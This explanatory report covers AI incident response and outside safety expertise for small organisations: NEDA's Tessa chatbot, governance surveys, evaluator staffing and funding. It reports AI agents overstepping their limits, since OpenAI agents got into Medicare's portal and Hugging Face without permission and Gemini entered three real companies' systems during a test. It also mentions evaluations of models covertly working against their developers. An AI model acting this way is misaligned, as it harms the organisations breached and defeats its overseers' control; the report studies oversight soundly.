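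In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder, tried Tessa because she had heard that NEDA was closing its helpline and promoting the chatbot. Tessa advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and to eat at most 2,000 calories a day. Maxwell posted her concerns on social media and sent NEDA screenshots. On 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving them, the charity announced that it had taken Tessa down. By then the generative feature had been available for at least about five months.

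NEDA could stop the chatbot quickly once it decided to, so the weak stages were noticing the fault and judging how serious it was. Ostroff and Maxwell were both outsiders. The response to the earlier complaints dealt with only a single answer, and nobody seems to have asked what else Tessa might say. About 2,500 people had used the chatbot, and according to Gizmodo, Maxwell pointed out that outsiders cannot tell how many of them got harmful advice. Cass could presumably have searched its logs for an estimate, but Rauws declined to give details of the event in early 2023, citing users' privacy.

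NEDA also had no good fallback when it took Tessa down, because it closed its helpline in the same month. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline in the previous year, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. People looking for help could still use a screening tool and a map of resources on the charity's website.

It is unclear how many people at NEDA worked on the chatbot's safety. WYSU's account does not identify anyone there whose job was to test it, though someone may have had that job. Thompson said NEDA's resources were limited. The charity did have access to experts, since Fitzsimmons-Craft's team had tested and studied Tessa, but the version they tested used prewritten answers. Their knowledge could have helped only if someone had called them back when the system changed.

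### Surveys of incident plans

Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) has the clearest figures on incident plans by company size. It had 351 respondents, and Pacific AI, which sells AI governance to healthcare organisations, sponsored it. In this survey, a playbook is a written plan for responding to AI incidents.

| Organisation | AI incident playbook | Person or office for AI governance | Policy on AI use | Annual AI training |
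|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 500 employees) | 36% | 36% | 55% | 41% |
| Medium (501 to 5,000) | 62% | 64% | 81% | 79% |
| Large (over 5,000) | 51% | 62% | 77% | 59% |

Small organisations are clearly behind. At most about 110 respondents worked for one, so the margin of error on the 36% would be about ten percentage points even in a random sample, but the gap to medium-sized organisations is 26 points. Large organisations may have a lower figure than medium-sized ones by chance, and some people in a company of 20,000 may not know whether it has a playbook.

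Small organisations more often had a rule about how staff may use AI than a plan for when an AI system fails. They can write such a rule in an afternoon and copy most of it from another firm. A plan is harder to copy because it has to name the person who can switch off a particular system.

Gradient Flow reports that 48% of all organisations monitor the AI systems they have in use. It gives the share of small organisations as 9% in its key findings and 29% in its closing section, and the overall figure is consistent with either. Even 29% would be low, but many small organisations had little to monitor, since only 4% of them had several generative AI systems in use, compared with 19% of large ones.

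Only 16% of organisations had tools for reporting AI incidents, and small ones were about as likely to have them as the rest. More than half of all organisations had a playbook, so at least two thirds of those with a playbook had no reporting tool. In a firm of 30 people, an email address or a shared spreadsheet would be enough for reporting incidents.

The sample probably makes small organisations look better prepared than they are. Gradient Flow recruited people partly through its own newsletter and Pacific AI's, whose readers are more interested in AI governance than the average manager. Pacific AI, the sponsor, has the opposite incentive, because it sells AI governance and benefits when its customers look unprepared. Its press release *2025 AI Governance Survey Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) quotes its chief executive saying that organisations which ignore the gap are "playing with fire",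 and offers a free set of policies, including one on reporting AI incidents. The survey's questions allowed only yes or no answers, so they couldn't show how thorough a playbook was, and Gradient Flow warns that very few of the playbooks it knows of are thorough.

The professional association ISACA polled people in audit, security, privacy and similar work about AI and received more than 3,400 responses. According to its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting one down. The 39% is more worrying, because auditors check things like whether a written process exists. They don't need to know how long a shutdown takes, since someone else would carry it out.

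In an early release from the same poll, ISACA (2026) reported that 32% of respondents thought they could halt a system within an hour. Asked who was responsible for harm, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the head of IT and 13% the head of security, while 20% did not know. It is reasonable to hold the board legally responsible, but a board that meets every two months cannot act quickly enough to shut down a system during an incident. Only 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators.

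Results looked slightly worse in Europe, where 59% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system and 21% said they could do so within half an hour (ISACA, 2026). According to a comment ISACA published with the results, handling a real incident requires not only a policy but also an owner, a way to escalate the problem, the authority to decide, a fallback and a procedure that staff have tried out. None of these requires a machine-learning specialist. ISACA funded the poll itself, sells training and advertises three new AI credentials in its press releases. Its published results do not separate large organisations from small ones.

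An organisation can also have a plan without having tested it. Insurance Business' *Widening 'AI proof gap' exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reports that nearly three quarters of organisations in a survey were piloting, expanding or running autonomous AI, but only one in five had tested a response plan for AI failures. The figures appear to come from the accounting firm Grant Thornton's 2026 AI Impact Survey, which asked nearly 1,000 business leaders, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues*. For the invented clinic group, a test could simply be switching the chatbot off one quiet afternoon and checking whether the phone lines can handle the calls.

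### What IBM's breach reports can show

IBM, which sells security products, funds an annual study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. In the 2025 edition, 13% of organisations reported breaches of AI models or applications, and another 8% did not know whether they had had one (IBM, 2025). Of the organisations that reported an AI breach, 97% had no access controls for AI, which limit who and what can use a system.

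*AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (IBM, 2026) describes a 2026 study of 602 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach. The study is therefore a poor source on how common breaches are, but a better one on how they happen. Incidents involving AI cost $5.33 million on average and others $4.70 million, according to *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026). A clinic group with 60 staff could hardly lose that much, so the sample probably consists mostly of larger companies. The 92% figure does not show that missing controls caused the incidents. That would require the same figure for companies without an AI incident, many of which may also lack controls.

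Estimates of how many organisations lack an AI policy also depend heavily on who is surveyed. *Policy Without Control* (ComplexDiscovery, 2026) reports that 68% of organisations in Ponemon's 2026 study had no AI governance policy. ISACA found that 25% had no active AI policy, and McKinsey found that 11% had no responsible AI policy. Ponemon studied companies that had just had a breach, ISACA asked auditors and security staff, and McKinsey asked people who worked on AI governance or AI investment. The three questions also differed. None of the figures is a good estimate for small firms.

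In the 2026 study, only 19% of the breached organisations said that their governance and security teams cooperated. A company can therefore be slow to respond even if it employs lawyers who know which AI systems it uses and security staff who could stop those systems. Incidents involving AI tools used without the employer's approval rose from 20% to 43% of the sample in a year. The people who write an incident plan cannot cover these tools if they don't know that staff use them. BSI, the British standards organisation, found in October 2025 that only 24% of businesses monitored their employees' use of AI tools.

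Reported rates of AI incidents depend heavily on how an incident is defined. *The Governance Gap* (2026), a survey of 252 people by the investment firm Georgian, found that more than half of technical decision makers in business software companies had seen an AI-related incident within the past year. The most common type was hallucination, when a model makes something up. IBM counted breaches of AI systems, which are much rarer. A chatbot inventing a clinic's opening hours may be an incident by Georgian's definition, but IBM would not count it.

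### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government system

Large, well-staffed organisations can also be slow. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, without permission. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Services Australia, which runs the portal, learned of this from an email in September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, although the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public.

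Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The dates in the table are Australian.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
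| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia opens the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness in its system | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute know | 92 |

The delay that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about is usually given as 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That figure is the time from the US date of the access, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email. Using the same country's dates for both events, the delay was 83 days.

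About two thirds of that time passed before OpenAI had recorded the incident. The company found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs, a review it began only after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The review depended at least on staff who could search that many records and on OpenAI having kept the records from June. A firm lacking either would probably never have found the incident. OpenAI also had both in June, but nobody was searching for incidents then.

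The other 29 days were a delay in telling people. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking first has some merit, because a false alarm from a famous company would create a lot of work for a government agency, but OpenAI could have told the agency after one day that it was investigating and might be wrong. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, accepted this at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, saying that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the access and the company's response.

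On 16 September, OpenAI also published a framework for reporting cases in which its models had acted against its intentions, along with six reports. The Medicare case was not among them, although the company had known about it for at least a month. Tom's Hardware points out that the framework puts cases affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track", which would explain the omission. There are good security reasons not to publicise a weakness before its owner has repaired it, but the owner still needs a prompt private warning, and in this case the warning came late.

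Services Australia also had problems handling OpenAI's report. It has a security centre that works around the clock, but the email arrived in a mailbox for tips from the public. That mailbox attracts hoaxes, and staff checked it once a day. They opened the email on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and on the following Monday began to check whether the weakness was real. The Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. If OpenAI had phoned the agency's head of cybersecurity, the agency could have begun checking days earlier without hiring anybody.

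A small organisation in the same position would have had a harder time. If an agent had got into the invented clinic group's booking system, the email would have gone to the practice manager, who might well have taken it for a scam. Services Australia needed penetration testers (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to confirm what OpenAI had told it, and the clinic group employs none. Its supplier does the half-time testing for the chatbot, but OpenAI would have had no reason to know the supplier exists.

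### Staff as a safeguard

Two other incidents in 2026 involved developers with large safety teams. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported.

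These intervals cannot be used to rank the companies because they measure different things. The four days run from one company's disclosure to another's discovery, and the three months run from the first breach to the announcement. Anthropic may have known for much of that time or for very little of it. NEDA acted on Maxwell's screenshots in less than a day, but it had little to investigate and was facing a scandal.

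Still, the cases suggest that having enough specialists does not ensure that a company will notice its own incidents. At both OpenAI and NEDA, somebody outside the organisation prompted the decisive step. Safety staff can only notice what they have time and a reason to look at, and a company that runs billions of agent tasks produces more records than they could read. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would review tests going back to November 2025 and add monitoring during the training of new models. Both measures would help the company notice incidents. He also promised that it would notify other organisations immediately, which depends less on expertise than on who has the authority to do so.

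Specialist staff appear to matter most after the first sign of trouble. OpenAI could search its old runs for other breaches and found activity on several Australian government websites. NEDA received at least one earlier complaint but seems not to have had a search done. These cases suggest that hiring specialists improves an organisation's chances of learning how far a problem extends, but does not guarantee that anyone hears about it in time.

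### Duties to report

Only some organisations have to tell an authority about an AI incident. The California, New York and Illinois laws require reports only from developers of the most advanced models, so NEDA and Cass would not have had to report under them, and neither would the invented clinic group. The clinic group's supplier might have to warn its customers if its contracts require it.

The Medicare case has pushed Australia towards its own reporting duty. The government plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026). On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks. However, the review only asks officials to consider time limits for reporting and sets no rule or start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations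 on Cyber Risks*, 2026). Information Age expects legislation in 2027. At the October hearing, Kwon said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

If a law had required OpenAI to notify Services Australia within three days of recording the Medicare incident, the email would have arrived by 15 August instead of 10 September. Services Australia would still have waited 57 days after the access, instead of 83. To shorten the wait further, a law would have to set how often developers must check what their agents have done and how long they must keep the records.

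A deadline that starts on discovery may discourage companies from checking for incidents, since they don't have to report incidents they never find. Developers that already want to know about their failures will look anyway, but legislators write such rules for the ones that don't. A regulator could reduce the problem by fining late discovery as well as late reporting, though it would then need to judge how soon a careful company would have noticed the incident. Very short deadlines also lead to more false alarms, which burden small recipients more than large ones. A government security centre can dismiss ten mistaken warnings in a morning, while a single one might take up a practice manager's week.

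If a law required every deployer to report AI incidents, the clinic group would have to tell the receptionist who noticed a badly timed appointment what counts as an incident and where to report it, and allow time for the report. Large companies have staff who can set this up. For small companies, a five-question form that goes to both the supplier and the regulator would probably produce more reports than fining them for not reporting.

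### Why databases miss small organisations

Researchers who want to know which AI systems fail, and where, often rely on public databases of incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that builds its entries from news articles. *European Companies Face AI Governance Gaps Amid Rapid Adoption* (2026), one of these entries, is about the European part of ISACA's poll. Because the monitor depends on news coverage, it includes this survey, in which nobody was harmed, but would miss the woman with chest pain, whom no journalist heard about.

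A failure at a deployer gets into a database of this sort only if somebody notices it, somebody tells an outsider, and a journalist finds it worth reporting. As an invented example, suppose that a small organisation notices 20% of its failures and tells outsiders about 10% of those, and journalists report 10% of what they hear. A large one notices 50% and tells outsiders about 30% of those, and journalists report 40% of what they hear because readers know its name.

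| | Small organisations | Large organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Noticed | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Known to outsiders | 200 | 1,500 |
| Reported in the news | 20 | 600 |

The database would contain 30 times as many failures from large organisations as from small ones, even though both had the same number, because moderate differences at each step multiply. A reader who assumed the entries were representative would conclude that small organisations have hardly any AI incidents.

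The bias could be weaker than this. Patients and customers can complain on social media without the organisation's help, as Maxwell did. Large companies also have lawyers and press officers who keep some failures private, while a small charity may tell a reporter everything. No one can measure the bias from the databases alone, because the missing incidents are not in them. Researchers could estimate it by asking a random sample of small firms about their failures and then checking which of those failures appear in the databases.

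When Maxwell's conversation with NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, became public, reporters already had a reason to call the charity, because NPR had reported a few days earlier, on 24 May 2023, that it was closing its helpline. Ostroff had complained about Tessa seven months before Maxwell's conversation became public, without comparable publicity. If NEDA had kept its helpline open and removed the generative feature after a private complaint, there might be no public record of Tessa.

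Databases can also file a failure under the wrong organisation. If the booking chatbot fails in 40 clinics, a news story will probably name the product company or the better-known model developer. The database then records one incident at a technology company. Anyone searching for incidents at clinics would find none, even though patients wrote to the chatbot at the clinics and nobody there checked what it told them.

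## Safety expertise from outside the organisation

The invented clinic group is unlikely to create a safety post for its 60 staff, but outsiders could do some of the work. The table lists possible sources of help for a small organisation and what each would leave undone.

| Source of help | What it covers | Who can get it | Cost | What the buyer must still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in the developer's model | General harms, such as help with weapons | Every customer | Included in the price | Test its own use of the model |
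| Free testing tools | Running and scoring tests | Anyone, though most tools need a programmer | Staff time | Write the test cases and fix faults |
| Third-party evaluators and auditors | Whatever the agreement names | So far mostly large developers | From nothing to a commercial fee | Fix faults and retest after changes |
| Public institutes | The most advanced models, general guidance | Developers for tests, anyone for guidance | Usually nothing | Apply the guidance |
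| Parent group or larger partner | Checks on suppliers, shared rules | Members and partners | Part of a wider arrangement | Check the tool on its own patients or customers |
| Software supplier | The supplier's own product | Its customers | Usually included | Ask for evidence and report failures |
| Shared testing service | Tests that several similar organisations need | Few, since most are still proposals | Probably a shared fee or public money | Supply data and check local differences |

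### A safe model in an unsafe product

Large developers train their models to refuse requests such as help with building a weapon, and may add filters that block dangerous answers. Any firm that builds on the model gets these safeguards without hiring anybody. Some products also limit what the model can do. Anthropic's Claude for Small Business connects Claude to accounting, marketing and contract software. According to Releasebot's *Anthropic Updates & Release Notes*, employees start every task themselves, and the model can access only what the employee using it could already access.

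How much these limits help depends on the customer. An employee can approve the model's plan before it starts or let it run unchecked. In a company of five where everybody can open the accounts, keeping the existing permissions restricts the model very little.

The developer's safeguards wouldn't have helped the woman with chest pain. Offering her an appointment on Thursday was the wrong answer to her message, but a filter for dangerous content would not have blocked it. The product company had probably instructed the model to offer the next free slot, the next free slot in the clinic's calendar was on Thursday, and a link to the booking system allowed the appointment to be booked. The developer never saw the instructions, the calendar or the booking system, so it could not have tested them together.

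In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), Bang An, Shiyue Zhang and Mark Dredze put harmful questions to 11 models with and without retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and passes them to the model along with the user's question. Many company chatbots work this way. Llama-3-8B, one of Meta's smaller models, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. Even safe models given harmless documents sometimes produced unsafe answers. Existing red-teaming methods also worked less well on these systems, so a company that tested its product with standard attacks could get a misleadingly good result.

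The 9.2% shows that a developer's test result for the model alone can be wrong by a factor of 30 for a product built on it. Because the questions were deliberately harmful, the figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary customers get a harmful answer.

Connecting a model to other software adds further weak points. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how, in 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI, found flaws in an OpenAI product that could use other software. OpenAI has its own security staff but still needed outsiders to find these flaws. The invented product company also links a model to other software, and it has only its half-time tester to look for flaws.

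Even experienced evaluators struggle to test whole products. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, explains that more factors can affect the result as a test widens from a model to a system and then to several systems working together. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, finds it very difficult to make test results informative outside the tested setting. A developer's test report can therefore help a product company choose a model but is a poor substitute for testing the finished product.

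### Free testing tools

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI, publishes Inspect, a free program for running evaluations. The user supplies a list of test messages with the expected outcome for each, connects Inspect to the system being tested, and chooses a scoring method, such as a fixed rule or a second model that grades the answers. Inspect sends the messages, scores the answers and keeps a log. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether models secretly work against their developers, adopted Inspect in November 2024. Hawk, a free platform for running large numbers of agent tests, also uses it, according to *Featured Research* from METR, a US nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do without human help.

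Inspect would save the invented company's engineer some programming, and she could rerun all her tests whenever the supplier changed the model. She would still have to collect the 300 messages and decide what counts as a failure. The clinic group's practice manager would need a programmer to use Inspect.

AI Verify, which Singapore's government launched in 2022, combines software tests with questions about how an organisation manages its AI. Its original tests suit models that sort or predict, such as one that scores loan applicants. A separate free tool, Project Moonshot, covers language models. A small deployer could answer the questions without a programmer, because the answers come from documents and conversations with staff.

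Open safety classifiers are models that label a message as harmful or harmless, and anyone can download them. Meta, Google, OpenAI and other developers have released them. They usually look for categories such as hatred, violence and sexual content, which don't cover a patient's message about chest pain. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, applies a policy that the user writes, so a company whose product receives such messages could give it a rule about symptoms.

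Suppose such a classifier catches 95% of the messages about chest pain and wrongly flags 2% of all others. Each month, the booking chatbot gets 20 messages about chest pain and roughly 10,000 others. The classifier would send a receptionist 19 of the 20, along with about 200 of the others, or about seven extra messages a day across all the clinics. That is little extra work for the sake of 19 patients. But one patient a month would still get the wrong answer, and the company wouldn't know either rate until somebody tested the classifier on patients' messages.

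Free guidance can help a buyer question a supplier. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes general principles for reporting test results, consistent with the advice of the US standards body NIST. The practice manager could use these principles to write a short email asking which version of the chatbot the supplier tested, how many messages it used and who wrote them.

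### How many people work for the evaluators

Third-party evaluators and public institutes have only a few specialists. The figures in the table are the most recent published counts or estimates and vary in quality.

| Organisation | Staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| METR | About 35 to 50 | Press reports, 2026 |
| Apollo Research | About 35 | Its own job advert, 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 75 | Outside estimate, 2025 |
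| CAISI | About 10 | Outside estimate, 2025 |

Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* gives METR around 35 employees, while CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR's website names 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy staff. The government figures come from the forum post that counted the whole safety field in 2025. The post listed CAISI only among the policy organisations, so its figure of 10 may leave out technical testers. It also gave Apollo Research 19 people, a little over half its present number, so the figures for the institutes may be out of date too.

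Even with the higher figure for METR, the four organisations have about 170 people, less than half of the 373 safety staff that the firm Glass.ai found at four developers.

Most of METR's assessments concern the largest developers. Its website lists 22 risk assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, and METR carried out 19 of them in partnership with a developer. Nine of the 19 covered only OpenAI, seven covered only Anthropic, two covered both, and one, a joint risk report, covered both along with Google and Meta. The other three assessments covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, without the companies' involvement. None of the 22 tested a product that a bank, a hospital or a small software company had built on somebody else's model.

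Apollo Research has similar clients and reports in *About Apollo* that it ran evaluations "for all major labs" in 2025. It also sells Watcher, a tool that monitors AI agents writing code. A smaller company could buy Watcher but would still need somebody to respond to its warnings. The two government institutes also concentrate on the most advanced models, and OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both.

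It makes sense to concentrate on large developers because a fault in a widely used model can reach thousands of products. One evaluator who finds such a fault may protect more people than she could by testing a single clinic's chatbot. But further testing of the model will not reveal failures that come from a clinic's calendar or a product company's instructions.

More money would not quickly change this. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was short of talent, not money. METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, about twice the cost of the specialist in the invented example. Apollo Research is also growing. According to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), it had three people in its new San Francisco office and hoped to have at least ten there by the end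 of the year.

Commercial evaluators may grow faster. Vals AI, a start-up that measures how well models perform tasks in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. Its work is closer to what a small product company needs, since a comparison of models on insurance claims, for example, would help the company choose one. The company would still have to test its own product.

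### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers whose models METR had tested most often, promised outsiders much more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer and can follow a model through its training instead of testing it shortly before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

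Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic's staff may share almost everything with them except users' data, legal matters and the design of the models. METR can publish its analysis, and Anthropic can ask it to black out only information in categories defined in advance.

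OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, compares the terms of the agreements, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the subject of each assessment.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
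| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and nothing public about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and only two seem free to speak to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. thezvi identifies a more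 serious gap, which is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would at least know where information is missing.

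Embedding evaluators in a company also ties up scarce staff. If the six METR employees at Anthropic are all technical staff, about a quarter of METR's 25 technical staff are working on one company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a developer like Anthropic, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

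METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some support to Krell's concern. The Mother Jones article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the researchers acknowledged this weakness in their own report.

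### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. METR avoids this problem by taking no payment for its risk assessments and no donations from employees of the leading developers, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. It has also published unwelcome results, such as a review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One problem was the evidence from a staff survey, which had a small sample and insufficiently detailed questions.

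METR's donors fund its work because of what the most advanced systems might do, so a small organisation could not rely on the same model. Other evaluators need income from their clients. OpenAI pays outside assessors in money or computing credit, reviews their drafts for confidential information and never ties payment to a favourable result, according to the website of Stan Ventures, a marketing firm. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC he worried that an assessor could still expect fewer contracts after an unfavourable report.

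Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has the same weakness, because Anthropic pays for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies have also had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic thinks funding for this work should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

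An evaluator with three equal clients loses a third of its income if one leaves after a harsh report, while an evaluator with 300 equal clients loses a third of 1%. Evaluators that serve many small firms might therefore find it easier to be strict than those that serve a few large ones. They could still become more lenient over time if small firms choose whichever evaluator passes the most products. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, wants the government to license evaluators because he fears that they will otherwise start "rubber-stamping stuff".

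### Tests that reached real companies

Outside testers also make mistakes. Irregular, an Israeli firm, tests how well AI models can hack. During one of its tests in May 2026, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier disclosed similar incidents in tests run by Irregular, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

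The fault lay in the test environment. Google said its model mistook the companies' websites for part of the test and stopped before doing further damage. Meta said its case did not involve an escape from a secure environment or an advanced attack. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Irregular described Google's case as the same problem that had already come to light, and said it had told all the developers in late July.

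Google learned what its model had done about two months after the test. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google notified the authorities but then kept the matter from the public for about seven weeks, on the grounds that its safety checks had worked as intended. The four developers employ large security teams but still relied on the contractor to keep the tests contained.

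Irregular may not be the only firm with this problem. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found cases where a model's activity went beyond the intended limits of a test. To measure what the model could do, OpenAI ran these tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have, so an ordinary product test would probably carry less risk.

The Irregular cases show a risk of sharing expertise. If four developers hire the same specialist firm, their test environment may be better than if each built its own, but one fault can affect all four. Shared software carries a milder version of this risk. A scoring error in Inspect could distort tests at AISI, METR and Apollo Research at once, though Inspect has so many users that somebody would probably notice.

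A small customer would be less able than Google to check its tester, but it could take simple precautions. The hypothetical clinic group could require an outside tester to work on a copy of the booking system filled with fictional patients, so that a mistake cannot cancel a real appointment. The contract could also require the tester to report any accident within a day to a named person with a telephone number.

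### Larger partners and software suppliers

Small organisations most clearly get outside help through something they already belong to or buy, such as a hospital group or a larger hospital's records system. At the American Hospital Association's Microsoft-sponsored round table, Mark Boucot, who runs two small hospitals in the West Virginia group WVU Medicine, described a division of work that others could copy, in which staff from several professions write AI policies for the whole group and each hospital decides how far to apply them. Essentia Health, a Minnesota-based group whose territory is 85% rural, tries out every tool before using it widely, because products often perform worse in practice than in suppliers' demonstrations. Its smaller hospitals benefit from these trials without running their own.

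The results of a trial at the group's main hospital may not apply to the smaller ones, though, and a partner has its own priorities. The invented clinic group does not belong to a hospital chain, so its nearest equivalent is the chatbot's supplier. The supplier knows the product best and can correct a fault for all its customers at once. But it earns money by selling the product, so its evidence will tend to cover what the product does well. It may also fail to tell customers about changes, as NEDA says happened with Tessa.

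Customers sometimes have more influence than they use. Laura Kreofsky, who works on rural health at Microsoft, told the round table that new government funding for rural health care had "suddenly made every vendor interested in rural markets". She advised hospitals to use this interest to insist on models that fit their patients. A single clinic group has much less influence, but a supplier would find it harder to refuse 20 customers who all ask for its test results. They could also ask for notice before the supplier changes the model, and for a warning whenever another customer reports a serious failure.

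### Proposals to pool expertise

A large enough group of small organisations could afford to share an AI safety specialist, much as EU privacy law lets several public authorities share a data protection officer. This precedent makes a shared AI officer plausible, but it doesn't show how well sharing works in practice. A data protection officer can also reuse most of her legal knowledge from one council to the next, while someone who tests chatbots has to learn each council's services, forms and typical questions.

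Trade associations could help in a different way. Amy McDaniel, the head of Iowa Specialty Hospital, serves on an Iowa Hospital Association steering group that helps rural hospitals develop AI policies and structures. A good policy is easy to share because it needs few changes from one hospital to the next. The group could also collect failures that its members report and turn each into a test message for all of them. This would cost little and preserve cases such as the chest pain booking.

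Bielick and colleagues proposed shared testing for hospitals, which would help those with too few patients for a precise test. Twenty hospitals that each have 30 sepsis patients a year could together measure a prediction model's accuracy as precisely as the large hospital in the earlier example. They would first have to agree on when sepsis begins and record it in the same way.

The pooled result would be an average, however. If the model scored 0.75 in 19 of the hospitals and 0.55 in the last one, the average would be 0.74, and the last hospital would keep using a model that is little better than guessing. Its own 30 patients would give a range of roughly 0.44 to 0.66, which is low enough to reveal a problem. So each hospital should compare its own result with the pooled one, even though its own is too imprecise to use alone.

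Legislators have concentrated on making auditors easier to find and trust. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, and another law that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which a government authorises to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Connecticut and Virginia have taken similar steps, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, would do so nationally. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, similarly recommends accrediting evaluators, along with public testing tools and help connecting third-party evaluators with AI companies.

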